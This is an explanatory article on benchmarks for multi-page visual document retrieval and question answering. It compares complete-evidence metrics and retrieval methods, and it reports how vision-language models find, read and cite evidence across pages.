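A model can't combine two pages if the retriever passes on only one of them. The usual retrieval scores give partial credit for each gold page found, which is how a retriever could score well on DocHop-QA while usually missing part of the evidence. *VL-DocIR* (Ott, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as a success only if the retriever finds all of its gold pages. On this October 2026 benchmark, the best system finds them all within five results for more than nine in ten questions about a single page, but for little more than a quarter of questions about two documents.

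### Partial and complete credit

Suppose a question has two gold pages, and a retriever ranks one of them 2nd and the other 14th. If the reader receives the top ten pages, it gets only one of the two.

Recall@*k* is the share of a question's gold pages that appear in the top *k*. Here Recall@10 is 1/2.

nDCG@*k* (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order. A gold page at rank *r* earns 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The score is the total for the top *k* divided by the highest total that any ranking could earn. With two gold pages the highest total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39.

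RecallAll@*k* is 1 if every gold page is in the top *k* and 0 otherwise. Its average over many questions is the complete-evidence recall. nDCGAll@*k* is nDCG@*k* multiplied by RecallAll@*k*, so ordering affects the score only when every gold page is in the top *k*.

| Score | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| nDCG | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| RecallAll | 0 | 1 |
| nDCGAll | 0 | 0.54 |

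Ordinary nDCG can give the less useful ranking a higher score. A retriever that puts one gold page first and misses the other has an nDCG@10 of 0.61. A retriever that puts the two pages 9th and 10th scores only 0.36, although it gives the reader both pages needed for the answer. With nDCGAll, the first retriever scores 0 and the second still scores 0.36.

### How the questions were made

Ott and colleagues collected 29,641 documents: Wikipedia articles, arXiv preprints, medical papers from PubMed Central, and proxy statements, which US companies send to shareholders before a vote. The proxy statements are the longest, at 42 pages on average. All the documents were originally web pages, so the collection contains no scans or handwriting. Software turned each document into a long image and cut it into pages, moving the cuts where possible to keep tables and figures whole. This produced 388,548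 pages.

For questions about two pages of one document, Ott and colleagues chose pairs of pages with similar wording, measured by tf-idf, and slightly favoured pages with more content. For questions about two documents, they first paired documents with similar opening text, then chose a page from each in the same way.

A vision-language model described the images on the chosen pages. A model then received the pages, their HTML code and the descriptions, and wrote ten questions with answers, noting which parts of the pages supported each answer. For two-page questions, Ott and colleagues instructed the model to write questions that required both pages. They called the two documents "12345" and "54321" in the prompt because the models tended to write "Document 1" into the questions.

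This produced 388,389 questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, which had written most of them, then rated how clear each question was, how plausible its answer was, and whether the question made sense without the document. It also checked for phrases such as "in the table". This filtering removed 30% of the questions, leaving 271,760. In a human-labelled sample, about 14% of the questions kept should have been removed.

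Software also discarded two-page questions whose evidence was all on one page. However, Ott and colleagues did not test whether a model could answer the remaining questions with one gold page removed, so some may still be answerable without both pages.

### Results by type of evidence

The best system combines three rankings based on ColNomic, a retriever that represents each page image as many vectors. One ranking comes directly from ColNomic, another adds a score for the whole document, and the third uses a second model to reorder ColNomic's top 25 pages. Its RecallAll@10 is 80.6%, averaged equally over six question types.

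The figure is 86.2% if every question counts equally, but that average is a poor measure of multi-page retrieval because 76% of the questions need only one page. A retriever that found the right page for all of those questions and failed on the rest would score 76% on this average, compared with 33% if the six types counted equally.

Ott and colleagues give the breakdown for the top five results, averaged over the four sources of documents:

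| Where the evidence is | Questions | All gold pages in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One item on one page | 86,196 | 93.4% |
| Several items on one page | 120,624 | 94.4% |
| Two adjacent pages | 11,972 | 71.4% |
| Nearby pages that are not adjacent | 3,392 | 69.0% |
| Pages far apart in one document | 2,563 | 66.3% |
| Pages in different documents | 47,013 | 27.6% |

Whether two pages are in the same document matters much more than how far apart they are within it. Cross-document results vary by source, from 49.8% on Wikipedia to 14.1% on arXiv.

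Ott and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from the size of the collection by removing every page that was not evidence for any question, which left 38,551 pages. For pages far apart in one arXiv paper, ColNomic's RecallAll@5 rose from 69.4% to 94.6%, so the removed pages had caused most of those failures. For pages in different arXiv papers, it rose only from 11.2% to 20.8%.

On cross-document PubMed questions in the smaller collection, ColNomic had a Recall@5 of 57.7% but a RecallAll@5 of only 31.4%. If each question has two gold pages, ColNomic found exactly one of them for about 53% of the questions, and Recall@5 counts each of those questions as half correct.

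### Splitting the question

These failures may come from how such retrievers score pages. They turn each word or part of a word in the question into a vector, find its best match on the page, and add up the match scores. If most of a question is about one document, pages from that document can fill the top results.

Query splitting tries to prevent this. Suppose the question is which of two invented companies, Harlow Foods and Penrose Energy, paid its finance chief more in 2025. The method works as follows:

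1. A language model splits the question into one about pay at Harlow and one about pay at Penrose.
2. The retriever ranks all pages separately for each.
3. Software takes the top page from the Harlow list, then the top page from the Penrose list, then the next page from each, and so on, skipping duplicates.

The top five then include at least two pages from each list. This works for a fan-out question that names both companies. It is less useful for a chain like the one about the northern region, because nobody can write the sub-question about K3 before reading the map. A search agent could read the map first, then search again.

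Ott and colleagues tried three versions of splitting with the retriever ColQwen2.5, and only one improved complete-evidence recall overall. That version raised RecallAll@5 on cross-document PubMed questions from 14.3% to 28.0%. The gain suggests that many of the questions already name what they need from each document, so they may test fan-outs more than chains.

### Adding a score for the whole document

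Document-context scoring deals with a different problem. A page deep in Harlow's proxy statement may list what the finance chief earned without naming the company, and hundreds of other proxy statements contain similar pages. The method uses the rest of the document to identify the right one:

1. Before any search, software pools the vectors from all pages of a document and groups similar ones into a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster gives one context vector.
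2. For each question, the retriever scores a page in the usual way.
3. It scores the page's document in the same way, using the context vectors instead of the page's own.
4. It adds the two scores.

In symbols, the score for page *p* of document *d* is

*s*(*q*, *p*, *d*) = *s*_page(*q*, *p*) + *s*_doc(*q*, *d*).

Every page of Harlow's statement gets the same bonus for matching "Harlow Foods", even the page that never mentions the name. But when a question is about two companies, all pages of the document that matches best get the larger bonus, and those pages can push the other company's page out of the top results.

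The table shows RecallAll@5, in percent, for ColQwen2.5 alone and with each method:

| Source | Adjacent pages: alone | Split | Context | Different documents: alone | Split | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48.9 | 48.2 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 32.9 |
| Proxy statements | 36.3 | 37.5 | 57.3 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| arXiv | 68.5 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| PubMed | 73.9 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 5.1 |

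Context scoring helped with adjacent pages in all four sources, most of all in proxy statements. It made cross-document results worse in every source except proxy statements. Results were best with about 32 context vectors per document for cross-document questions and 128 or more for most other question types.

A system therefore needs some information about the question to choose the better method. Combining the methods' rankings avoids that choice, which may be why the combined system did best overall.

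### Faulty labels and missing alternatives

People checked 800 of the questions, including whether each marked page was correct and necessary. They found that 93.3% of all the questions they checked were fully correct, compared with 88.5% (177 of 200) of the cross-document ones. PubMed's cross-document questions were the worst, with the wrong evidence marked for 10 of 50.

These faults are too rare to explain the low cross-document scores. Even if it failed on every faulty question, an otherwise perfect retriever would still score about 88%, far above 27.6%. When Ott and colleagues corrected the faults they had confirmed and rescored the systems, the ranking did not change.

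The choice of page pairs is harder to correct for. Two pages with similar wording are likely to resemble the same question, so a retriever will probably find both. The sales table and the map in the invented annual report share few words, so this method would rarely pair them. VL-DocIR probably contains few such chains, and its scores within one document may overstate how well retrievers handle them.

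The scores could also be too low if other pages contain the same facts as the gold pages, because RecallAll doesn't count them. With query splitting, ColQwen2.5 found both right documents about twice as often as it found both gold pages. Ott and colleagues suggest that the exact page is hard to find in a long document, and that other pages in these documents may also contain the evidence.

### Double-Bench: one acceptable page for every hop

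Double-Bench allows for such substitutes. Shen, Wang and colleagues present it in *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* It has 5,168 questions about 3,276 documents, which total 72,880 pages. Each hop of a question has its own list of acceptable pages, and retrieval succeeds if the top *k* pages include at least one from every list.

If the invented report printed its map again on page 17, the list for the map would contain pages 17 and 31, and the list for the sales figure would contain page 4. Finding pages 4 and 17 would then count as a success, but it would count as a failure under RecallAll if only pages 4 and 31 were marked as gold.

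Shen and colleagues made the lists by having software search every page of the question's document. Annotators then corrected 8% of the labels. A page in another document could still be missing from the lists. The rule also doesn't cover the summary sentence on page 2, which gives the answer without supplying either hop. A retriever that found only page 2 would fail, even though the reader could answer from it.

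The best retriever tested, a version of ColQwen2.5, succeeded with its top five pages on 89.5% of single-hop questions, 69.3% of two-hop questions and 69.6% of three-hop questions. With only its top page, it succeeded on 32.6% of the two-hop questions. Under the per-hop rule, that is possible only if the same page is acceptable for both hops. So at least about a third of the two-hop questions don't require two pages, and success on them doesn't show cross-page retrieval.

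### How other benchmarks score retrieval

Few benchmarks check for complete evidence in any form. Of the 42 that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in October 2026, 35 score each page or document independently and five test search in several steps. The review places only two, Double-Bench and M3DocVQA, in its category for sets of evidence. M3DocVQA did not originally score complete sets, but later researchers used its labels to do so. VL-DocIR is not among the 42.

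In 13 of the benchmarks, questions typically have at least two relevant pages, so the labels could be used to score whether a system found all the evidence. Eight of those 13 score each page independently instead. That is reasonable when any one relevant page is enough, as in much of web search, but it doesn't show whether a reader has every page the answer needs.

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight, received the highest total in the review, 21 out of 24. Its 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages took 12,000 hours of human work, and its results appear on MTEB, a public leaderboard for retrieval models. A vision-language model first picked out possible evidence pages. People then rated each page as irrelevant, critically relevant or fully relevant.

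In the invented report, page 2 would be fully relevant, while pages 4 and 31 would be critically relevant. A score based on these labels could count finding either page 2 alone or pages 4 and 31 together as a success. Loison and colleagues instead report ordinary nDCG@10, so finding only page 4 or only page 31 still earns credit. The best single retriever scored 59.8 out of 100, and a text-based system that used a second model to reorder its results scored 63.6. For most types of question, the best retriever's score fell by about 2.4 points for each additional relevant page.

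VL-DocIR may overestimate how well the retrievers it tests would work for real users, because models wrote its questions with the pages in view. For ViDoRe V3, Loison and colleagues had people write some questions this way, and had people or a model write others from summaries alone. The best retriever's nDCG@10 on multi-hop questions was 68.8 when the writer had seen the page, 37.8 when a person had seen only a summary, and 39.8 when a model had. The questions may differ in other ways too, but a writer who can see a page is likely to borrow its wording, and real users usually can't see the page.

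### From retrieved pages to answers

Ott and colleagues did not test a reader, and they note that retrieving every required page doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Complete-evidence recall still helps interpret answers. If a reader had every gold page and answered wrongly, the retriever probably didn't cause the error. If a gold page was missing and the answer was right, the answer probably came from a substitute page, the reader's training data or a guess. Ordinary recall separates these cases less clearly because a score of 50% may mean that the reader had one of two pages for every question, or both pages for half the questions and neither for the rest.

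ViDoRe V3 gives an idea of how often models fail after retrieval. Loison and colleagues called a question hard if none of six language models could answer it without documents. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54.7% of the hard questions correctly with the best retrieval system and 64.7% with images of all the marked pages. Even with perfect retrieval, then, more than a third of its answers were wrong. Many of these questions ask for a single fact, so the remaining errors include misread pages and grading mistakes as well as failures to combine evidence.

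Double-Bench has a similar test for multi-hop questions only. According to the preprint *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, GPT-4o answered 53.8% of them fully correctly when given the contents of the gold pages, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 64.3%. The models often picked out the most distinctive clues in the question and used them to eliminate candidates until one answer remained, rather than following the hops in order. This can be a legitimate way to combine evidence, but a model may reach the right answer from a few clues without using every page that the retriever found.

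## FoveDoc-Bench: the right pages are found but not used

Even when a retriever finds every page with the needed evidence, a model may answer as if some of it were missing. Xia and colleagues built FoveDoc-Bench, published in October 2026, to measure how often this happens. They gave small vision-language models page images that contained the evidence, then added text extracted from the same images by OCR. On questions meant to require two pages, the added text raised their main model's accuracy from 15.3% to 28.7%.

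### The same pages with and without text

The benchmark has 2,346 questions about 1,173 documents of 16 to 24 pages. Each document has one question about a passage on a single page and another meant to combine passages from two pages. Xia and colleagues generated the questions from excerpts of the documents. They checked that every question had an answer and that every excerpt matched a passage in the source, but neither check shows that a two-page question needs both pages.

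The retriever, ColQwen2, selected 16 pages for each question. This made retrieval easy, since 16 pages are at least two-thirds of each document, and the selection included every gold page for 2,344 of the 2,346 questions. Wrong answers are therefore almost never due to a missing page.

Software selected the 16 short blocks of text from those pages whose wording best matched each question. The main model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered each question with and without these blocks. If it answers *b* of *n* questions correctly only with the text and *c* only without it, the accuracy gain from the text is (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

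OCR text raised accuracy on one-page questions from 35.0% to 50.6%, a slightly larger gain than on two-page questions. Text from the PDF's own text layer, which has no recognition errors, roughly doubled both gains and brought one-page accuracy to 69.1%. OCR had lost part of the evidence, and on average the best OCR block contained only 76% of a gold passage.

The model could score low on two-page questions even if it had no trouble combining evidence. If it can use each passage 35.0% of the time, independently of the other, it would use both 12.3% of the time (0.350²). With OCR text, the same calculation gives 25.6%. The actual scores, 15.3% and 28.7%, are slightly higher. This comparison is rough, because the questions differ and a document that is easy to read makes both passages easier to use. Still, it suggests that most failures on two-page questions happen before the model has both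 facts.

Xia and colleagues also tested the exact text with six models on the first 400 questions of each type: Qwen3-VL in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics3-8B. Text helped every model on both types, by 19 to 36 points for the Qwen models and 29 to 61 for the other two. Those two received reduced images so that 16 pages would fit, which may have inflated their gains. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the gain shrank from 28 points for the smallest model to 23 for the largest on two-page questions, and from 36 to 23 on one-page questions.

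### Crops and red boxes

To find out why the text helped, Xia and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-2B several other additions to the 16 page images. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Added to the page images | Two-page questions | One-page questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 selected blocks of OCR text | +14.1 | +16.5 |
| All the OCR text from the 16 pages | +17.9 | +22.1 |
| The 16 selected blocks as image crops | +12.3 | +15.2 |
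| Red boxes around the 16 blocks on the pages | +0.5 | −3.0 |

The model did even better when it was given all the OCR text and had to find the evidence itself, so the blocks cannot have helped only because software had already picked out the relevant ones.

The crops had the same resolution as the pages and came without extracted text, yet they recovered 87% of the gain on two-page questions and 92% on one-page questions. So the model doesn't need the evidence as extracted text, and it can read much of it from the image at that resolution. The results with boxes show that marking the right place on the page is not enough.

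Xia and colleagues conclude that the model can read the evidence but cannot find it among 16 dense pages. This explains the results with crops better than the results with boxes, because a box around a passage should help a model that only has trouble finding it. Most of the 16 boxes probably surrounded irrelevant text, and a small model may not treat a red box as a hint. But most of the 16 crops were probably irrelevant too, so separating a passage from its page seems to matter in itself.

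The model probably also has some trouble reading. On one-page questions, the crops added 15 points and the exact text added 34. Better selection of the blocks may explain part of that difference, but the full OCR text added 22.

Doubling the number of text blocks or switching to a reasoning mode changed the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two-page questions by at most 3 points. Having the model break each question into smaller ones lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, so planning the steps was probably not the main difficulty.

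### Removing the gold pages

Extra text might help for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as making the model answer more carefully. To test this, Xia and colleagues replaced gold pages with other pages from the same document and kept the total at 16.

On two-page questions, the gain from OCR text fell from 12.5 points to 6.6 with one gold page missing and 3.0 with both missing. On one-page questions, it fell from 14.9 to 4.3 with the gold page missing. About three-quarters of the gain depended on having the gold pages.

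Part of the rest of the gain came from answers repeated on other pages. For 12.4% of the one-page questions and 4.8% of the two-page questions, the text blocks from the remaining pages contained the expected answer, as page 2 of the invented annual report does. Without these questions, the gain was 2.8 points on both tasks. Text from an unrelated document produced no detectable gain, so the text format alone does not explain the improvement. The remaining 2.8 points probably come from general context in the rest of the document.

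These figures measure how much the text helps, but not how often a model can answer with a gold page missing. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tests this directly on multi-page questions from MMLongBench-Doc. Given only the gold pages, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 39.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 18.5% without the gold page that a retriever ranked lowest, and to 15.9% without the one ranked highest. Removing one page thus cut accuracy by more than half, but the model still answered about a sixth of these questions correctly without complete evidence.

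In the same study, the smallest Qwen3-VL scored 51.0% on single-hop questions and 29.0% on multi-hop questions, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 74.4% and 49.9%. Two independent chances to make a mistake would produce much of this steady gap, which the study treats as a sign that larger models still have particular difficulty combining evidence. If each multi-hop question took two steps, each as hard as a single-hop question, the expected scores would be 26.0% (0.510²) and 55.4% (0.744²). Only the larger model scored below this expectation, and some of the questions need more than two pages, which would lower the expected score further.

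### Text, charts and figures

In Xia and colleagues' test on MMLongBench-Doc, which has many questions about charts and pictures, adding text hardly changed the overall score. Of the 838 answerable questions with marked evidence, Qwen3-VL-2B answered 22.0% correctly from images alone and 22.3% with text added.

This average combines two opposite effects. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on 129 questions whose evidence was only text, and fell by 4.6 points on 285 questions whose evidence was only in charts or figures. Text extracted from a chart loses its layout. Unrelated text did no detectable harm on FoveDoc-Bench, so an incomplete version of the right evidence may be more misleading than unrelated text.

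*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* found no such loss with Qwen3-VL-8B. The table compares the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding text to page images. A question with several types of evidence counts under each type.

| Type of evidence | Qwen3-VL-2B, 16 retrieved pages | Qwen3-VL-8B, gold pages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +5.2 | +11.0 |
| Table | +1.9 | +10.6 |
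| Figure | −2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chart | −4.0 | +2.2 |

The larger model received the full text of the gold pages, extracted by a parser designed to preserve headings and tables. The smaller model received short blocks of text selected from 16 pages. Any of these differences could explain why text hurt one model on charts and helped the other, so the loss on charts is not a general rule. But in both tests, text helped least where the evidence was graphical.

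A question labelled as visual may still be answerable from text, as in Pottanigari and colleagues' tests. *PILAR* (2026), a study of search over document collections, found that OCR text contained the answer to about 74% of the questions classified as visual. On these questions, a model given the text of the gold pages outscored one given only their images.

### Resolution and reasoning

The low image scores may partly reflect how little detail the models received. A vision-language model divides an image into visual tokens, the units it processes. Xia and colleagues report that a 512 × 512 pixel page takes 267 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL. Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) used about 950 per page as the starting point for their retrieval tests in *Loud and Clear*.

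Jo and colleagues measured the effect of resolution on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, giving it only the gold pages. Accuracy on SciEGQA, a set of questions about scientific documents, rose from 65.7% to 81.0% when they raised the budget from 1,000 to 32,000 visual tokens per question.

Xia and colleagues' crops improved accuracy even though they were no sharper than the pages, so low resolution can't explain the gain. But the crops gave the model additional tokens for each passage. Jo and colleagues found that enlarging a blurry image, which adds tokens but no detail, also improved accuracy. Some of the gain from crops may therefore come from processing the same passage more thoroughly.

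Jo and colleagues also made the evidence stand out without enlarging it, by whiting out everything on the page except the relevant regions. With the token budget fixed, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points on SciEGQA and 0.8 on ViDoRe V3. Adding separate crops to the pages helped on SciEGQA but lowered accuracy on ViDoRe V3, where the crops took up tokens that could have gone to the pages. These effects are much smaller than those on FoveDoc-Bench, but the model in these tests was larger and had no other pages to search.

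A model may also read a page correctly and then reason less about it. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems as text and as images. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text and 30.7% with an image of the text. When it transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its transcript, it scored 94.8%. Across their tests, most models wrote much shorter answers to images and often skipped the working.

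With real pages from scientific papers, however, the models generally answered questions better from page images than from text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images and 51.9% with text. So Xia and colleagues' results don't show that models are generally bad at reading pages. Shorter reasoning is also unlikely to explain the FoveDoc-Bench results, because a reasoning mode made little difference there.

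### VELD-QA: larger models and human questions

FoveDoc-Bench doesn't show whether models with more than 8 billion parameters fail in the same way. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, including some of the strongest available. People wrote all 15,000 questions, which are about charts, tables and pages with complex layouts, and marked the gold pages. Only about 10% of the questions cite more than one page, and Sourati and colleagues caution that a citation doesn't prove a page is necessary. VELD-QA therefore mainly tests whether models can find and read evidence.

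The table gives accuracy on the 1,452 test questions for five of the models, in percent. Partly correct answers earn half credit.

| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Top 3 retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
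| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |

For 9.2% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a full answer, even with the gold pages. Table questions make up 37% of the test questions but 62% of these failures. Some of the questions may be faulty. Sourati and colleagues reviewed them but don't estimate how many errors remain.

Retrieval was harder when the evidence was on several pages. The top three results from ColPali, one of the retrievers, contained 85.2% of the gold pages for one-page questions but 70.0% for questions with at least two. Complete-evidence recall on the multi-page questions may be lower, because it counts a question only if all its gold pages are retrieved.

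The closest comparison with FoveDoc-Bench comes from questions for which the top three pages included all the gold pages. The chart questions are excluded because their documents have only one page. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the top three pages than with the gold pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9, although they received at most two unnecessary pages. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

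Large models can also fail to use a page they are given, but the newest models in this test mostly avoided the problem when there were few extra pages. Their scores fell 35 to 39 points when the retriever missed a gold page. When they were given whole documents, their scores stayed within 5 points of their gold-page results. They read documents of more than eight pages in batches. The single-page charts make the gap between whole-document and gold-page scores look smaller than it is for long documents.

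Adding human transcriptions of the cited tables to the gold pages raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points. For tables from financial reports, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The transcriptions supplied exact values but also showed the model which table to use, so the gain reflects both better reading and easier search. Oracle tests on DocScope, another long-document benchmark, similarly suggest that perception and fact extraction are major difficulties.

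### How models locate evidence internally

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that connect a question to its evidence. A model processes text and images in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, hid a sentence or picture in a long mixture of text and images and scored each head *h* by

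*S*ₕ = (1/|*q*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*),

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the attention from question token *i* to evidence token *j*, and |*q*| is the number of question tokens. The score is the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to the evidence. Some heads attend to certain positions whatever the question is, so Li and colleagues subtracted the score each head got when the question was only "N/A".

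In six models, 4.4% to 10.2% of the heads accounted for half of the total positive score. When Li and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, its score on a version of MMLongBench-Doc fell from 48.2% to 5.7%. Switching off random heads lowered it only to 32.2%. The highest-scoring heads are evidently important for answering questions about documents. They also do more than search long inputs, because switching them off hurt performance on visual reasoning benchmarks too.

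The heads that found a sentence shown as an image were mostly the same as those that found ordinary text, with an average overlap of 79%. For text and pictures, the overlap was 51%. This suggests that a model can search a picture of text much as it searches characters. But the tests that identified the heads had one hidden item and no dense pages, so they don't show why small models miss passages in FoveDoc-Bench or whether the heads can gather two pieces of evidence.

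Attention to the right place doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that the deeper layers of several models attended strongly to the evidence in an image even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the regions these layers attended to improved accuracy. Here the model has located the evidence but not used it properly, which differs from Xia and colleagues' explanation. However, Liu and colleagues used single images, which are easier to search than 16 pages.

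In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied what they call a two-hop problem. To say which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in from a photograph, a model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. They counted only questions where the model could name the subject of the picture, but 11 of 14 models still recalled facts less accurately from a picture than from text. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, scored 28% from pictures, while the language model it was built on scored 44% with the name in writing.

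In the three LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues examined, a clear representation of the subject appeared only in the middle or late layers, after the early layers that normally retrieve facts about a named subject. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised the subject early and lost little or no accuracy. When the researchers copied early-layer outputs from the underlying language models into the LLaVA models, they recovered 35% of the lost answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Step-by-step prompting also helped many models, raising Pixtral Large from 56% to 71%. This was probably because writing down the name gave the models text to work from.

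The second hop in this study is a fact stored in the model, while in the invented annual report it is a figure on another page. Late recognition could therefore explain why a model fails to recall a fact about a picture, but the study doesn't test whether it also prevents a model from using a second page.

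## DocScope and BRIDGE: correct answers without a complete chain of evidence

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asks models to show the evidence for their answers about long documents, and grades that evidence separately from the answers. Of the 18 models compared, even the one with the most complete evidence gave a full chain for only 29% of its correct answers. In many of the other 71%, the model cited the right pages and stated the right facts, and its only fault was an inaccurate box around the evidence, so an incomplete chain doesn't by itself show that a model used a retrieval shortcut.

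### What the model has to produce

DocScope, released in May 2026, has 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs, which average 51 pages. Annotators marked evidence on several pages for 649 questions (57.7%) and on a single page for 397 (35.3%). The other 78 (6.9%) are unanswerable. A system that got every cross-page question wrong could therefore score at most 42.3%, compared with 66.3% on MMLongBench-Doc.

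Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions from page images. Six models then tried to answer them without the documents, and Feng and colleagues discarded the questions that proved answerable this way. They did not test whether the questions could be answered with one gold page removed, so some of the 649 may still need only one page.

Datasets about multi-page documents typically record a short answer and the page numbers of the evidence, but not the steps that connect them, according to *DocSeeker* (2026), a paper on training models to ground their answers in evidence. For DocScope, 13 annotators also drew boxes around the evidence on each page and wrote down the facts it contains. The average question has four marked regions and five facts.

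The model receives the whole document as page images. It must end every sentence that states a fact from the document with a citation giving the page number and the corners of a box on that page. It then gives a short final answer.

### One question in four stages

The question about the northern region in the invented annual report shows how the scoring works. The gold pages are 4 and 31, and the gold regions are the K3 row of the table and the northern label on the map. The gold facts are that K3 had sales of €36 million and that the northern region is K3.

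Suppose a model gives K3's sales as €36 million and cites page 4, with a box around the whole table. It then gives sales in the north as €36 million and cites the summary on page 2. Its final answer is "€36 million".

1. **Pages.** The model cited pages 2 and 4. Half of its pages are gold (precision), and it found half of the gold pages (recall), so its F1, which combines the two, is 50%.
2. **Regions.** GPT-5.5 looks at page 4 with both sets of boxes drawn on it and labels each gold region covered, imprecise or not covered. A box around a whole table counts as covering one row, so the K3 row is covered. Strict F1 gives credit only for covered regions, while lenient F1 also accepts imprecise ones.
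3. **Facts.** Qwen3.6-Plus checks whether the model's cited sentences state each gold fact on page 4. They do, so fact consistency is 100%.
4. **Answer.** Qwen3.6-Plus compares the final answer with the gold answer and marks it correct.

Page 31 doesn't count in the second and third stages because the model did not cite it. Feng and colleagues score regions and facts only on correctly found pages so that one missed page doesn't lower all three scores. A low region score then suggests that the model has trouble locating the right regions within a page, regardless of how well it finds pages.

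The example shows the drawback, since the model gets full marks for regions and facts without having used the map. The rule also means that models are compared on different evidence, because GPT-5.4 found 72.4% of the gold pages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 90.1%. If GPT-5.4 missed the harder pages, it has an advantage in the region score.

### Results for the leading models

These are the scores of the six commercial models, in percent:

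| Model | Pages (F1) | Regions (strict F1) | Regions (lenient F1) | Facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 39.7 | 58.9 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 44.5 | 55.3 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.8 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 78.9 | 29.6 | 45.5 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 71.9 | 59.4 | 62.7 |

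Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 75.5% of the unanswerable questions. If the scored questions have the same mix as the full benchmark, its total score means it must also have answered at least 66% of the cross-page questions correctly. On MMLongBench-Doc, the same calculation gave no more than 32% for any system.

Every model here scores lower on regions than on any other stage, and a model with better region scores isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.4 has by far the best region scores but the fewest correct answers. GPT-5.5, which judged its regions, comes from the same company, but I doubt favouritism explains the lead, since the judge only compares boxes on an image.

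### What counts as a complete chain

Feng and colleagues call a chain of evidence complete if the model cites every gold page, locates every gold region and states every gold fact, even if it also includes extra citations. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of complete chains among correct answers, at 29.1% (136 of 468).

The published breakdown also shows which parts were missing, so the rate can be recalculated without the boxes. All figures are percentages of each model's correct answers:

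| Model | Complete chain | Only the boxes incomplete | Complete if boxes are ignored (calculated) | Pages, boxes and facts all incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 57.5 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.2 | 40.0 | 59.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | 43.2 | 60.5 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 14.6 |
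| Qwen3.6 Plus | 9.0 | 41.3 | 50.3 | 22.4 |

These models cited all the gold pages and stated all the gold facts for half to two-thirds of their correct answers. GPT-5.4 falls from first place to fifth when the boxes are ignored.

Feng and colleagues describe the answers in the last column as "completely unreliable", which is too strong. An answer that cites three of four gold pages falls in this group, because a missing page nearly always also means a missing region and fact. The totals also seem to include correct refusals of unanswerable questions, which have no chain of evidence to complete. Excluding these refusals would raise GPT-5.4's rate only to about 30%.

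### Does a missing chain mean a shortcut?

Models, like people, seem able to read the right row of a table without being able to give its coordinates as decimals. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the whole document, it drew two large boxes on one page that happened to include the gold row of a table. When it had only the gold pages, it drew a smaller box around the wrong row. GPT-5.4 did much the same with a financial table. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models drew tighter boxes than their spatial precision allowed.

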